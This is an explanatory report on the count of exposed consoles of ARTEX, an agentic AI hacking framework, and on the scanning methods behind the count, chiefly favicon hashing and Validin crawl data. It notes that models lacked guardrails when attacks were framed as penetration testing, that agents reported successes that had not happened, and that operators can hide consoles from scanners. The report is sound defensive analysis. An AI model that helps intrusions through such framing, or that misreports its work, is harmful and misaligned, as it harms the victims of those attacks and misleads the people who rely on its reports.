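# The count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles after the framework's removal from GitHub

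## ARTEX, its removal from GitHub, and the December 2026 count

ARTEX is an open-source hacking framework that lets AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own next steps, do much of the work of breaking into a computer network. Anyone who found its code could read, copy and change it. On October 8, 2026, ARTEX's author removed the code from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share software. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, published by The Hacker News on December 4, 2026, reports that ARTEX control consoles appeared at 8,427 internet addresses between June 1 and November 24. At 7,596 of those addresses, about 90%, the console first appeared after October 8.

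The Hacker News, a security news site, credits the count to researchers who track the framework. It links that credit to a post on the website of Intezer, a company whose software automates parts of a security team's work, such as investigating suspicious emails. Intezer may also have supplied the article, but the evidence is inconclusive. The byline is only the outlet's name, and the link carries a tag that lets Intezer see which visitors came from The Hacker News. Companies often add such tags to links they place themselves, but an outlet can add one too.

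Intezer sells automated investigation, a commercial interest that bears more on the article's advice than on its count. The article argues that lists of attackers' addresses and file hashes go stale and that defenders should watch for patterns of behaviour instead, which suits Intezer's business. The count uses records from Validin, a company that stores what web servers return to an automated scanner, so other researchers with access to those records could repeat it.

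### The terms behind the number

Every machine on the internet communicates through an IP address, a number that network equipment uses to deliver data to it. One machine can offer several services at the same address, distinguished by port numbers. Secure web pages usually travel over port 443, and email over others. A host, in this kind of measurement, is a machine that answers at one IP address. When someone installs ARTEX on a rented server, the server's IP address and the console's port together locate the console.

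The console is the web page from which an operator, the person or group that runs the installation, controls ARTEX. It is exposed if anyone on the public internet can reach the page, even if the page then asks for a password. The console runs on the operator's server and never on the victim's machine, so the 8,427 addresses are not a count of victims. They are also not a count of attackers, because an operator who moves to a new server adds a second address, and The Hacker News cautions that many consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, the testers whom organisations hire to attack their own systems.

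A GitHub repository is a folder that holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. Any user can fork a public repository, which means making a copy that they control and can alter and publish, sometimes under a new name. If the owner later deletes the original, the forks remain.

### What ARTEX does

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The client agrees to it in advance and sets its limits, hoping to find weaknesses before a criminal does. ARTEX automates these tests, and the same steps work equally well against a target that has not consented.

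*ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) describes ARTEX as a program written in the programming language Go, with a built-in web console. Its developer, who goes by Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese, also maintains ScopeSentry, a platform that finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for weaknesses.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one from an outside provider. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on installations that attackers controlled. According to the FBI, this is because these models are capable and cheap and show no visible guardrails when an operator presents the task as penetration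 testing.

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, gives the clearest account of how the operator and the framework's agents divide the work. The operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The framework uses a shared graph, a store of linked records, to track the systems the agents find, the weaknesses in those systems and the progress so far. The operator has relatively little to do once a task has begun.

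Poireault describes ARTEX as a command-and-control platform, a term that usually means software for sending orders to machines an attacker has already broken into. Cisco Talos found that ARTEX does not include a traditional system of this kind, although operators can attach one, and some have installed one alongside it. The console directs the agents, but controlling a victim's machine takes further tools, so the two descriptions are compatible if "command and control" refers to the agents.

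Defenders worry most about speed. The FBI says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator powers or close to them, in under three hours. The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may well set off alarms, but defenders have little time to act on them. The FBI adds that people with minimal technical skill can run complex operations against several targets at once. The agents are far from reliable, however. Poireault cites researchers at the security company Check Point who found large attacks that cost a few hundred dollars and needed little human input, but also agents that failed at tasks and reported successes that had not happened.

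### From release to the December count

- July 2026: Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August as the month of release, but the FBI, Cisco Talos and Poireault all give July. By the FBI's estimate the project gathered between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within ten weeks.
- August: Attackers were using ARTEX by this month at the latest, according to the FBI.
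- From September: Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in a campaign that took in government, defence and industrial organisations and the IT management company ConnectWise, as Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reported from Microsoft's findings.
- Late September to early October: An unidentified attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), and the FBI puts the number of people whose personal information the attacks exposed at about 67,000.
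- October 7: The security company CrowdStrike described the South Korean campaign in public.
- October 8: Autumn-27 removed the repository.
- October 21: Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940.
- October 30: Google's security teams published defensive guidance in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the friends being other frameworks of the same type.
- November 4: India's national computer emergency team warned financial and cryptocurrency organisations that a group it tracks as Crafty Falcon had attacked them with ARTEX and similar tools, Poireault reported.
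- November 5: The internet-scanning company Censys reported 1,465 hosts with an exposed console, a figure given by Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*.
- November 13: The FBI issued its warning. On the same day Amazon described one ARTEX operation that stole credentials for AI models and used them to pay for further theft, and another that used live deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Greig, reporting both documents, also mentioned attacks on Japanese financial institutions.
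- December 4: The Hacker News published the count of 8,427.
- December 5: The FBI followed its November warning with the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which treats ARTEX as one example of a wider shift towards automated attacks. "Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI in both documents and implies nothing about how clever the agents are.

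Sources differ on the size of the ConnectWise attack. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, the separate cloud environments of individual customers, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. The FBI described this as a compromise that "enabled access" to those tenants. The reprint of the warning in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated November 19, instead uses the phrase "attempted sign-ins". The reprint's wording is safer because Microsoft also said, in a passage that Greig quotes, that most of the group's targeting had failed.

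### The author's statement

Autumn-27, the developer, removed the code from GitHub; GitHub did not. None of the accounts describes an act of enforcement, although the headline "taken down" can suggest one. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a message on the developer's GitHub page in which Autumn-27 acknowledged that malicious actors had recently misused ARTEX, denied any association with the attacks, and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". Autumn-27 also announced plans to make ARTEX closed source, so that the public could no longer read or copy new code, and to stop updating it.

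The Hacker News presents the removal as an attempt to slow the framework's spread, but the passages Cox reports read more like a disclaimer. The author stated who was responsible and withdrew from the public project. Someone could do both without expecting existing copies to disappear.

The removal date is also slightly uncertain. The FBI and The Hacker News both give October 8. Greig gives that date for the statement and writes that the developer "eventually" removed the repository, so the removal may have come later. A delay of a few days would mean that some consoles counted as appearing after the removal in fact appeared before it. But with 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week after the removal, such a delay could not account for most of the 7,596.

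### Whether the state attribution came first

The Hacker News writes that security vendors had already tied ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions by the time it was removed from GitHub, but the dated documents suggest that the removal came first.

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on October 7, one day before the removal. Poireault reports that CrowdStrike's analysts judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. CrowdStrike did not present the attack as a Chinese state operation. The attribution to a state-aligned group came in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21, thirteen days after the removal. Poireault also places CrowdStrike's report early in the month and Microsoft's later. Google's guidance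 and the FBI's warning came after both.

The Hacker News may have confused the date of the intrusions with the date of their attribution. Storm-0940 was already active in September, so state-aligned use of ARTEX preceded the removal, although Microsoft had not yet publicly named the group. Another vendor could have made the connection earlier, which would make the Hacker News sentence correct, but the sentence names no vendor. According to the FBI, the developer acted after "public disclosure of malicious usage". The disclosure of the day before concerned data theft from South Korean financial institutions by an attacker CrowdStrike had not tied to any government.

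## What an exposed console is and how scanners recognise it

A console counts as exposed if strangers can reach its page, even if they see only a login form. An exposed console may therefore be well secured, and a researcher can confirm that it is exposed without typing anything into the form.

An operator can avoid exposing an ARTEX console by configuring the server to accept connections from a single address, or by reaching the console through a private encrypted tunnel. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site Internetua, writes that it is unclear why hundreds of these systems are reachable from the internet. The most likely reason is convenience, since the operator of a rented server can then use the console from any browser.

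### Victims, copies of the code and private installations

A scanner that looks for exposed consoles finds the operator's end of an attack, not the victim's. A hosting company could therefore have a hundred consoles on its network and no victims among its customers. The Hacker News points out that a victim's machine holds no ARTEX program file, so a company that wants to know whether ARTEX agents have attacked it has to search its own logs for traces of their traffic. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of these traces from the FBI's December notice. The word "artex" can appear in file names or in the user agent, a label that a program sends to a web server to identify itself. Attackers may also change the label to something that sounds harmless, such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

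A console is also different from a copy of the code. Forking a repository on GitHub takes one click and doesn't require a server, and most people who do it may never run the program. One copy can also be used for any number of installations. The English translation of ARTEX had more than 6,900 forks by November 24, but that count is a poor measure of how many people had a console running. News coverage has blurred the distinction. Syzov uses "copies" both for the hundreds of exposed installations and for the dozens of code repositories that remain on code-sharing sites. The headline of TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* suggests a software leak, although the article is about servers.

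Scanners cannot find private installations. If a firewall drops every connection from unfamiliar addresses, a scanner gets no reply. In its November warning, the FBI cited more than 1,600 exposed consoles and judged that the total number of deployments, including those behind firewalls and in private networks, was probably much higher. It did not estimate how much higher, and internet scanning cannot determine this. Careful operators are the most likely to hide their consoles, so the exposed ones probably over-represent beginners, hurried operators and people with no reason to hide.

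### Whether the consoles were open without a password

On November 6 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that Censys had found more than 800 ARTEX deployments that anyone could reach without a password. Syzov's article, which appears to be a translation of TechCrunch's, attributes the claim to Censys's blog post and warns that outsiders could use the consoles to launch their own attacks. Three days later Noam Alum, who writes for Suriq, a company that sells server monitoring, disputed the claim in *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026). On Alum's reading, the Censys post says only that the consoles are public but don't need to be. The post describes no way to bypass the login and no default password.

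The number is the best evidence that Alum is right. Censys found 1,465 hosts, and about 650 of them were in two groups of identically configured servers. Subtracting those leaves about 815, which both Alum and TechRadar give as the number of distinct installations. TechCrunch's "more than 800" deployments is almost certainly this figure. Censys reached it by setting aside near-identical servers, regardless of whether they had passwords. A separate count of consoles without a login would have matched it only by coincidence, or if every distinct installation lacked a password.

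Lake's own summary of the post also refers to hosts "running exposed instances" and does not mention logins. Nor did TechRadar, which covered the findings at some length, report a missing password on the consoles. It did report 32 publicly accessible directories on ARTEX hosts, which are folders whose contents a web server lists for any visitor. One of them exposed an operator's entire home directory, including the command history. Anyone could read those files without a password, but they were separate from the console, and an operator can leave a folder open on a host whose console requires a password. People retelling the findings may have confused the two kinds of exposure.

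Syzov's article also cites Silas Cutler, a security researcher at Censys, who may have told TechCrunch's reporter something that the post leaves out. But nobody has published a count of consoles that let a stranger straight in. A scanner could make a rough count by separating servers that return a working dashboard from those that return a login form. Finding out how many of the login forms accept a weak or default password would require trying one, which is unauthorised access in many countries.

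The concern that strangers might take over other people's consoles therefore rests on a claim that the evidence does not support. Because the consoles are exposed, defenders can find them.

### How a favicon match works

Scanners have to distinguish a console from the many millions of other pages that web servers return. The December count relied on the favicon, the small icon a browser shows in the tab beside a page's name. ARTEX has its own favicon, which is the same in every installation unless somebody replaces it.

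A scanner does not look at the picture. It computes a hash, a short number that a fixed calculation produces from the bytes of a file. Suppose that an imaginary program called Kettle has an icon of only four bytes, with the values 12, 200, 7 and 55. (A real icon has hundreds or thousands.) A toy hash function could start from zero and, for each byte in turn, multiply the running total by 31, add the byte and keep the last four digits:

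- 0 × 31 + 12 = 12
- 12 × 31 + 200 = 572
- 572 × 31 + 7 = 17,739, which leaves 7739
- 7739 × 31 + 55 = 239,964, which leaves 9964

The hash of the Kettle icon is 9964. Finding Kettle consoles then takes five steps:

1. A researcher installs Kettle on a test machine, takes its icon and computes the hash, 9964.
2. A scanner connects to a server somewhere on the internet and requests its web page. The page usually gives the location of the icon, and if it does not, the scanner tries the customary one.
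3. The server returns the icon file, and the scanner applies the same hash function to it.
4. The scanner, or a researcher working from its records, compares the result with 9964.
5. If the two numbers are equal, the IP address goes on the list, along with the port and the time of the visit.

An icon's hash is always the same on every machine, and changing the icon's bytes almost always changes the hash. If the first byte of the Kettle icon were 13 instead of 12, the running total would go through 13, 603 and 8700 and end at 9755. The search for 9964 would miss that server, even though a person could not tell the two icons apart. Real hash functions mix the bytes much more thoroughly than this toy, so even a tiny change gives an unrelated result. Opening an icon in an image editor and saving it again is often enough to break the match.

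Accidental matches are rare with the 32-bit hashes commonly used for favicon searches. A 32-bit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, while the toy function has only 10,000, so unrelated icons would often collide under the toy function. Among 100 million unrelated icons, the expected number of accidental matches to a given 32-bit value is about 0.02. When an icon search returns the wrong server, it is usually because that server holds the same file.

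Researchers rarely have to do the scanning themselves, since they can search the stored records of companies such as Validin. Censys, another such company, has collected and packaged internet scan data for researchers since 2015 (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). A researcher who learns the ARTEX hash in October can still look up which servers returned the matching icon in August.

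### Why the icon caught renamed versions

People who fork a program tend to change the text its users see, such as the name, language and page title. The icon is a separate file, and it stays the same byte for byte unless someone replaces it. According to The Hacker News, the English translation and the renamed forks ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro all kept the original icon. A search for the word "ARTEX" could have missed ScopeWeaver.

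The icon search therefore counts a family of programs without distinguishing between them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet and shares the results with network owners, labels them separately. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) lists ARTEX and two of its forks, ScopeWeaver and AntiFox, as separate frameworks. Separate labels are more useful for finding out which version operators prefer, but measuring the whole family requires knowing which labels belong to it and adding their counts.

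Every ARTEX build has this icon, but other software could have it too. A developer might well reuse an icon, but the weekly figures make it unlikely that Autumn-27's other project, ScopeSentry, has the same one. Censys, as quoted by TechRadar, calls ScopeSentry "widely used", and servers come and go, so if it shared the icon, the search would have found a steady stream of new ScopeSentry addresses all summer. In August the search found fewer than ten new addresses a week, so any older product with the same icon must be rare.

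### Titles, site files, certificates and ports

A researcher can use several other features of a web server as a fingerprint, but each can miss real consoles or match servers that aren't consoles.

| Feature | Why it can miss a real console | Why it can match something else |
|---|---|---|
| Favicon | A fork has a new icon | A decoy uses a copy of the icon |
| Page title | A fork or translation has a new title | An unrelated page has the same title |
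| Title plus Next.js files | Either feature has changed | A decoy copies the whole page |
| Certificate issuer | The server has an ordinary certificate or none | Another organisation uses the same name |
| Port 8787 | The operator chose another port | Other software uses the port |

The page title is the text in the browser tab. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found about 1,300 consoles by title, according to Alum. Titles are easy to search for, but they are also easy to change. Censys found renamed and localised consoles, including one called "ARTEX MX". A search for the exact original title would miss that console, while a search for any title containing "ARTEX" would find it. The broader search can also match decorators' websites, because Artex is a British brand of textured ceiling coating. Some pages have no usable title, and The Hacker News could sort consoles by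 language only where the title was readable.

In a November 13 post, Cisco Talos reported using the title method to find more than 700 instances of PentAGI, another AI-driven penetration testing framework. The Shadowserver Foundation's scans showed a little over 400 on November 17 and fewer than 200 within the following week. The two groups' counts may differ partly because of their methods and partly because the number of exposed instances changed, as the drop in Shadowserver's own figure suggests. A researcher could separate the two causes only by running both searches on the same day.

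Censys combined the title with files belonging to Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Sites built with Next.js load scripts and style files from recognisable locations. These files alone can't identify a console, because a vast number of ordinary sites use the toolkit. Requiring the title as well makes a match much more reliable, since a decorator's website would be listed only if it had both features. However, a console drops off the list if either feature changes.

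Hunt.io found only 19 hosts by searching for certificates with "ARTEX" as the issuer. A certificate is a file that a server presents at the start of an encrypted connection to prove its identity, and it includes the issuer's name. Most public websites get theirs from a recognised issuer, but an operator can also generate one and enter any issuer name. The count may be low because a console that uses an ordinary certificate, or runs without encryption, has no "ARTEX" issuer name to find. Even if all 19 hosts were also among the 1,300 that Hunt.io found by title, the certificate search would have found only about 1.5% of them. This makes it a poor way to count consoles, though a match may still be a useful lead for someone investigating a particular server.

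Hunt.io also found 1,303 hosts that carried its own malware classification tag for ARTEX. This may not independently confirm the 1,300 found by title, because a company assigns such tags by rule, and the rule may rely on the page title. The two counts would support each other only if the tag were based on different evidence.

The port is the weakest identifying feature by itself. ARTEX uses port 8787 by default, and about three-quarters of the exposed consoles in the December count were on it. RStudio Server, a program for statistical work, has the same default, so a list of every machine that answers on that port would include many RStudio servers. A scan of port 8787 alone would also have missed the other quarter of the consoles, roughly 2,100 of the 8,427 addresses. The true share on other ports may be larger, because each address has 65,535 usable ports and scanners check the popular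 ones more often, which makes a console on an unusual port less likely to appear in the count.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a fingerprint works. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the search finds:

- precision = correct matches ÷ all matches
- recall = correct matches ÷ all real cases

Suppose 1,000 Kettle consoles are reachable on the internet and an icon search returns 900 hosts. On inspection, 855 of them run Kettle and 45 are imitations. Precision is 855 ÷ 900, or 95%. Recall is 855 ÷ 1,000, or 85.5%, because the search missed 145 real consoles. If a certificate search on the same day returns 19 hosts and all of them run Kettle, its precision is 100% but its recall is 1.9%. A defender who wants to block servers without hitting innocent ones will care most about precision, while someone estimating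 how widespread Kettle is needs both measures.

If both measures are known, the true number follows from the number of matches:

true number = matches × precision ÷ recall

For the icon search, this gives 900 × 0.95 ÷ 0.855 = 1,000. It follows that a count is too low whenever precision is higher than recall. If there were 300 Kettle imitations online instead of 45, the search would return 1,155 hosts. Recall would still be 85.5%, but precision would fall to 74%, and the count would be higher than the 1,000 consoles that exist.

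Alum concludes from the renamed consoles that every published ARTEX count is a minimum. A search by title does miss renamed consoles, but the count is a minimum only if the missed consoles outnumber the false matches. Alum gives no figure for false matches, so the conclusion is an assumption. It may well be right for early November, when a search that required both the title and the Next.js files would have excluded most accidental matches.

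Neither Alum nor The Hacker News reports precision or recall for any ARTEX fingerprint. The Hacker News cautions about moved consoles and legitimate users, but not about servers that match the icon without running ARTEX.

A researcher could estimate precision by drawing 200 matches at random, checking the stored page for each and counting the consoles. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of consoles, so researchers usually use a sample found another way. If a title search finds 200 verified consoles and the icon search also finds 180 of them, the icon search's recall on that sample is 90%. This usually overestimates its recall across all consoles, because an operator who changes the title is more likely than most to change the icon too, and both searches miss a console with both changes.

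### Decoys

Anyone can download the ARTEX icon and put it on a server that does not run ARTEX. The hash will match because the file is the same. Security researchers might do this to set up a honeypot, a machine built to attract intruders and record what they do, and find out who tries to break into a console. A prankster could do it to inflate the count of exposed consoles.

Unlike a decoy, an ARTEX console that a researcher installs for study is real, so the match is correct. Precision measures only whether the matched software is ARTEX, not whether its operator is a criminal.

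The low August figures are evidence against an older product with the same icon, but not against decoys. Few people had a reason to imitate ARTEX before CrowdStrike described the South Korean attacks on October 7, so any decoys would mostly have appeared after that date, in the same weeks as most of the 8,427 addresses. The number of decoys is unknown. Crude ones are easy to weed out because they tend to imitate dozens of unrelated products at once, and no real server would run them all. But a careful copy of the console's page would pass any check on the icon, the title or the site files.

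A server's behaviour is harder to fake than its display. The Shadowserver Foundation runs a network of honeypots and compares the addresses that contact them with those where its scans have found attack frameworks. Between November 9 and 23, more than 80 addresses appeared in both sets. An imitation console would have no reason to send traffic to other people's machines, so these addresses are much more likely to be running a real framework. Shadowserver's scans found roughly 4,200 exposed frameworks of all kinds on November 23. The others may also be real, because a honeypot records only the traffic that reaches it. An operator who uses ARTEX against one chosen bank may never contact a Shadowserver machine.

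### Forks with a new icon

The search misses any fork whose developer has drawn a new icon, because the hash is different even though the server still runs ARTEX code. AntiFox may be one such fork. The Shadowserver Foundation saw its exposed instances increase from a handful to around 200 in about a week in November, faster than any other framework on the foundation's list. The Hacker News writes that every ARTEX build has the same favicon, but the forks it names are ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro, not AntiFox. If AntiFox has its own icon, the December count left it out.

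The simple remedy is to add the new icon's hash to the search, but this works only once somebody has noticed the fork. Searching for similar pages can find a fork that nobody has noticed yet. Censys has added a locality-sensitive hash called TLSH to its search data for web pages, computed from each page's text and code. TLSH gives similar results for similar files, whereas ordinary hash functions give unrelated results for two files that differ by one byte. A researcher can therefore search for pages within a chosen distance of the ARTEX console, which could turn up a fork with a new name and icon but the same layout.

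Raising the distance limit catches more heavily edited forks but also matches more unrelated sites built from the same components. TLSH works poorly on icons because most image formats compress the picture, so a small change to the drawing can alter much of the file. A hash computed from the visible pixels works better.

### Consoles behind a proxy

An operator can put a console behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives visitors' requests and passes them on to another machine. What a scanner then finds depends on how the proxy works.

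If a proxy in front of the console passes on every request, the icon's hash still matches and the console is counted correctly, but the listed address is the proxy's. A defender who reports that address to its hosting company may reach a firm that has never hosted the console, and blocking it may cut off unrelated websites that share the proxy. Some proxies also recompress images to save bandwidth, which changes the icon's bytes and makes the match fail even when nobody is trying to hide the console.

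Other proxies serve the console only to visitors who request it by its domain name. A scanner that works through IP addresses does not know the name, so it gets an error page or a different site, while the operator sees the console as usual. The console is still exposed, because any stranger who learns the name can open it, but a scan by address alone will miss it. A proxy that requires a password before it passes on anything, including the icon, hides the console more completely.

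Proxies can also make the count too high or too low. A console behind three proxies can appear as three addresses, while several consoles sharing a proxy can appear as one.

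## How the 8,427 consoles were counted

For the December count, researchers searched the web pages that Validin's crawler had stored between June 1 and November 24, 2026, for servers that had returned the ARTEX icon, and counted each IP address once. The Hacker News writes that they counted "every publicly exposed ARTEX console" in Validin's data, which does not include every exposed console on the internet.

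Each address counts once, whether a console ran there for an afternoon or two months. Two consoles on different ports of the same server count as one, and a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The total is cumulative, so it does not show how many consoles were running at the same time.

Investigators more often use icons to connect servers that belong to the same attacker. *Threat Hunting Power Up*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, lists favicon hashes among the traits that can link related servers. That works when the attacker has chosen an unusual icon. ARTEX's icon comes with the software, so a match doesn't indicate whether two addresses have the same operator.

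### What Validin's crawler visits

Validin's crawler, Crawlr, scans the internet continuously, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Threat Hunting*. SentinelLABS's *sentinelone-validin*, which describes a tool that brings Validin's data into a program for investigators, reports more than 850 million crawls a day. The stored data include the page's text, the headers the server sends with it, the icon and the certificate.

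Even at 850 million crawls a day, Validin cannot check every port on every IP address. IPv4, the older form of IP address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. If a crawl means one visit to one port, Validin would need about five days to try a single port on every address and about 900 years to try all 65,535 ports. Most addresses never answer, so a scanner can skip them after a quick test, but its operator still has to choose which ports to try and how often to return.

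Validin evidently tries ARTEX's default port, 8787, and at least some others, which The Hacker News does not name. Driftnet, a competitor, advertises coverage of more than 3,500 ports, or about 5% of all ports, with varying revisit times, in *Analyzing your exposure starts with one click*. If Validin's coverage is similar, a console on an uncommon port could have run all autumn without appearing in the data.

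The newer form of address, IPv6, creates a larger gap. It allows so many addresses that nobody can try them all, so scanners work from lists of addresses likely to be in use. Driftnet compiles its list from several sources. Scanners will miss a console that has only an IPv6 address unless that address is on their lists.

The December count may or may not include consoles that a proxy serves only by domain name. Validin's *API Docs User Guide* lists one crawl history for IP addresses and another for domain names, and The Hacker News does not specify which one the researchers searched. The scanning company Netlas similarly makes requests by both IP address and domain name and stores the responses separately.

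Some operators may have blocked Validin's crawlers. Scanning companies tend to reuse the same addresses, so an operator who recognises them can block them while leaving the console open to everyone else.

All of these gaps make the count too low. They would distort the August-to-November comparison only if Validin changed its coverage in between.

### First seen, last seen and lifespan

Validin's records include a "first seen" time and a "last seen" time, which its API guide defines as the times of the first and most recent observation windows. A window is a period, so these times may not be exact. In the guide's sample record, which links a domain name to an IP address, both times are exactly 18:00 UTC, one in April 2024 and the other in September, so Validin has probably rounded them. Rounding by a few hours makes no difference to a count by week.

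An ARTEX console's "first seen" time is when the crawler first retrieved the icon from its address, and its "last seen" time is when the crawler most recently did so. The lifespan is the time between them. It is usually shorter than the time the console ran, because the crawler rarely visits just as an operator switches a console on or off.

Suppose the crawler visits an address every five days, and a console for Kettle, the imaginary program from the icon example, runs there for twelve days. If the crawler visits on days 2, 7 and 12, it records a lifespan of ten days. If it visits on days 4 and 9, it records five days. Averaged over every possible timing, the recorded lifespan is seven days, which is shorter than the actual lifespan by five days, the interval between visits.

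The crawler can also miss very short-lived consoles entirely. If it visits each address every five days, it has a one-in-five chance of catching a console that runs for a single day, and it records a lifespan of zero for any it catches. Missing the rest lowers the count and makes the median lifespan too long, while the days lost at either end of each recorded lifespan make the median too short. The Hacker News does not report how often Validin returns to an address, so the net effect on the median is unclear.

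A recorded lifespan can also be too long. When a customer gives up a rented server, the hosting company may assign its address to somebody else. If one operator ran a console at an address for two days in October and another ran one there for two days in November, they could be recorded as one console that lasted a month. This should be rare across the internet, but less so at a hosting company with many ARTEX customers.

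### Why a newly seen console may be an old one

The 7,596 consoles that "first appeared" after the removal on October 8 are those that Validin first saw after that date. Some operators must have installed theirs earlier. One might have set up a console on October 6 that the crawler didn't reach until October 10. Another might have kept a console behind a firewall since August and opened it to the internet in November. A third might have run ARTEX all summer and then moved to a new server, whose new address was given a new first-seen date.

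The crawler's delay alone cannot account for most of the 7,596. If the crawler took exactly a week to reach every new console, those it first saw in the week after the removal would date from the week before. At the reported rate, there would be 900 to 1,300 of these, leaving more than 6,000 newer than the removal. For half of the 7,596 to be older than the removal, the delay would have to be well over three weeks.

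A typical delay of more than three weeks seems unlikely, given the median lifespan of 8 days. If the crawler left more than three weeks between visits, every recorded lifespan would be either zero or more than three weeks, and the median could not be 8 days. Validin must therefore return to many consoles within about a week. It could still be slower to find new ones, since a crawler may prioritize addresses that have answered before.

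A change in the crawler would be a more serious problem. If Validin had started visiting port 8787 much more often in mid-October, consoles that had been running for weeks would all have looked new. First sightings would have risen sharply, then fallen once the crawler had worked through the backlog. The reported figures stay between 900 and 1,300 a week, so there may have been a small backlog, but not one large enough to explain most of the increase.

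Anyone with access to Validin's data could test whether its crawler had changed by looking at RStudio Server, statistical software that has the same default port as ARTEX. The removal of ARTEX from GitHub gave nobody a reason to install RStudio Server. If first sightings of it on that port also jumped in October, the crawler had changed, and if they stayed level, it probably had not. The Hacker News does not report such a test.

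The remaining uncertainty is that Validin's dates cannot distinguish new operators from existing ones who moved a console or made it publicly accessible. In all of these cases, an address that had never shown the icon begins to show it.

### The weekly figures

The totals are consistent with the weekly rates that The Hacker News reports. The 7,596 consoles over the 47 days from October 9 to November 24 average about 1,130 a week, near the middle of the reported range of 900 to 1,300. Subtracting 7,596 from the total of 8,427 leaves 831 consoles that Validin saw by October 8.

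| Period in 2026 | Days | New consoles | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 to October 8 | 130 | 831 | 45 |
| October 9 to November 24 | 47 | 7,596 | 1,131 |
| Whole window | 177 | 8,427 | 333 |

New consoles appeared at an average of 45 a week before the removal, but the rate rose sharply over that period. Validin saw fewer than 10 a week in August, so that month added at most about 40 of the 831. June should have added almost none, because Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July, and July probably added no more than August. Most of the 831 must therefore have appeared between September 1 and October 8, at an average of roughly 140 a week.

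The Hacker News compares August with the weeks after the removal and leaves out the period between them, when new consoles were already appearing at more than ten times the August rate. After Autumn-27 took the code down, the rate rose about another eightfold.

About 4,200 consoles, half of the cumulative total, were online in the final week. The other half had already disappeared from Validin's data. The 4,200 includes consoles that were online at any point in those seven days. If 900 to 1,300 of them were new that week, as in other weeks, then 2,900 to 3,300 had first appeared earlier. The number running at any one moment was probably between that range and 4,200.

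Icon matches can rise without more people installing the software. After researchers disclosed a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, the security company Bishop Fox recorded a dramatic jump in cPanel icons within days. A newly disclosed flaw gives companies little reason to install a program, so decoys may well account for much of that jump. Publicity about ARTEX could have had a similar effect in October. But decoys set up in response to news tend to appear together, and new ARTEX addresses were still appearing at 900 or more a week in late November, so decoys may make up part of the total without explaining the sustained rate.

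### Lifespans that the end of the window cut short

The consoles had a median recorded lifespan of 8 days, and 1,458 of them (17%) stayed reachable for 30 days or more.

The 17% is misleading because most of the consoles were first seen too late to reach 30 days. The window closed on November 24, so only a console that Validin had first seen by October 25 could have a recorded lifespan that long. At the average rate, about 2,750 consoles would have appeared between October 9 and October 25. Adding the 831 earlier ones gives roughly 3,600 that could have reached 30 days, and 1,458 of them did, or about 40%. The share could be from 37% to 48%, depending on how the new consoles were spread over the weeks.

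The median has the same problem. A console that Validin first saw on November 20 has a recorded lifespan of no more than four days, even if it is still running today. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, meaning the true value is at least as large as the recorded one but is not yet known. Up to half of the lifespans in the ARTEX data may be censored, since half of the consoles were online in the final week.

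An example with five imaginary Kettle consoles shows how large the effect can be. For simplicity, the example assumes that the crawler checks every address every day.

| Console | First seen | Running on November 24? | Recorded lifespan | True lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 12 | No | 4 days | 4 days |
| B | November 21 | Yes | 3 days | 10 days |
| C | October 20 | No | 20 days | 20 days |
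| D | November 18 | Yes | 6 days | 30 days |
| E | October 30 | Yes | 25 days | 40 days |

The recorded lifespans are 3, 4, 6, 20 and 25 days, with a median of 6, while the true lifespans have a median of 20. Leaving out the three consoles that were still running when the window closed would leave only A and C, with a median of 12 days. That is still too low, because the longer a console lasts, the more likely it is to be running when the window closes and so to be left out.

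A standard remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, uses each console for as long as the crawler observed it:

1. List the lifespans that ended inside the window. Here they are 4 days (A) and 20 days (C).
2. At day 4, count the consoles with a recorded lifespan of at least 4 days. There are four (A, C, D and E), and three of them outlasted day 4. The estimated chance of surviving past day 4 is 3/4.
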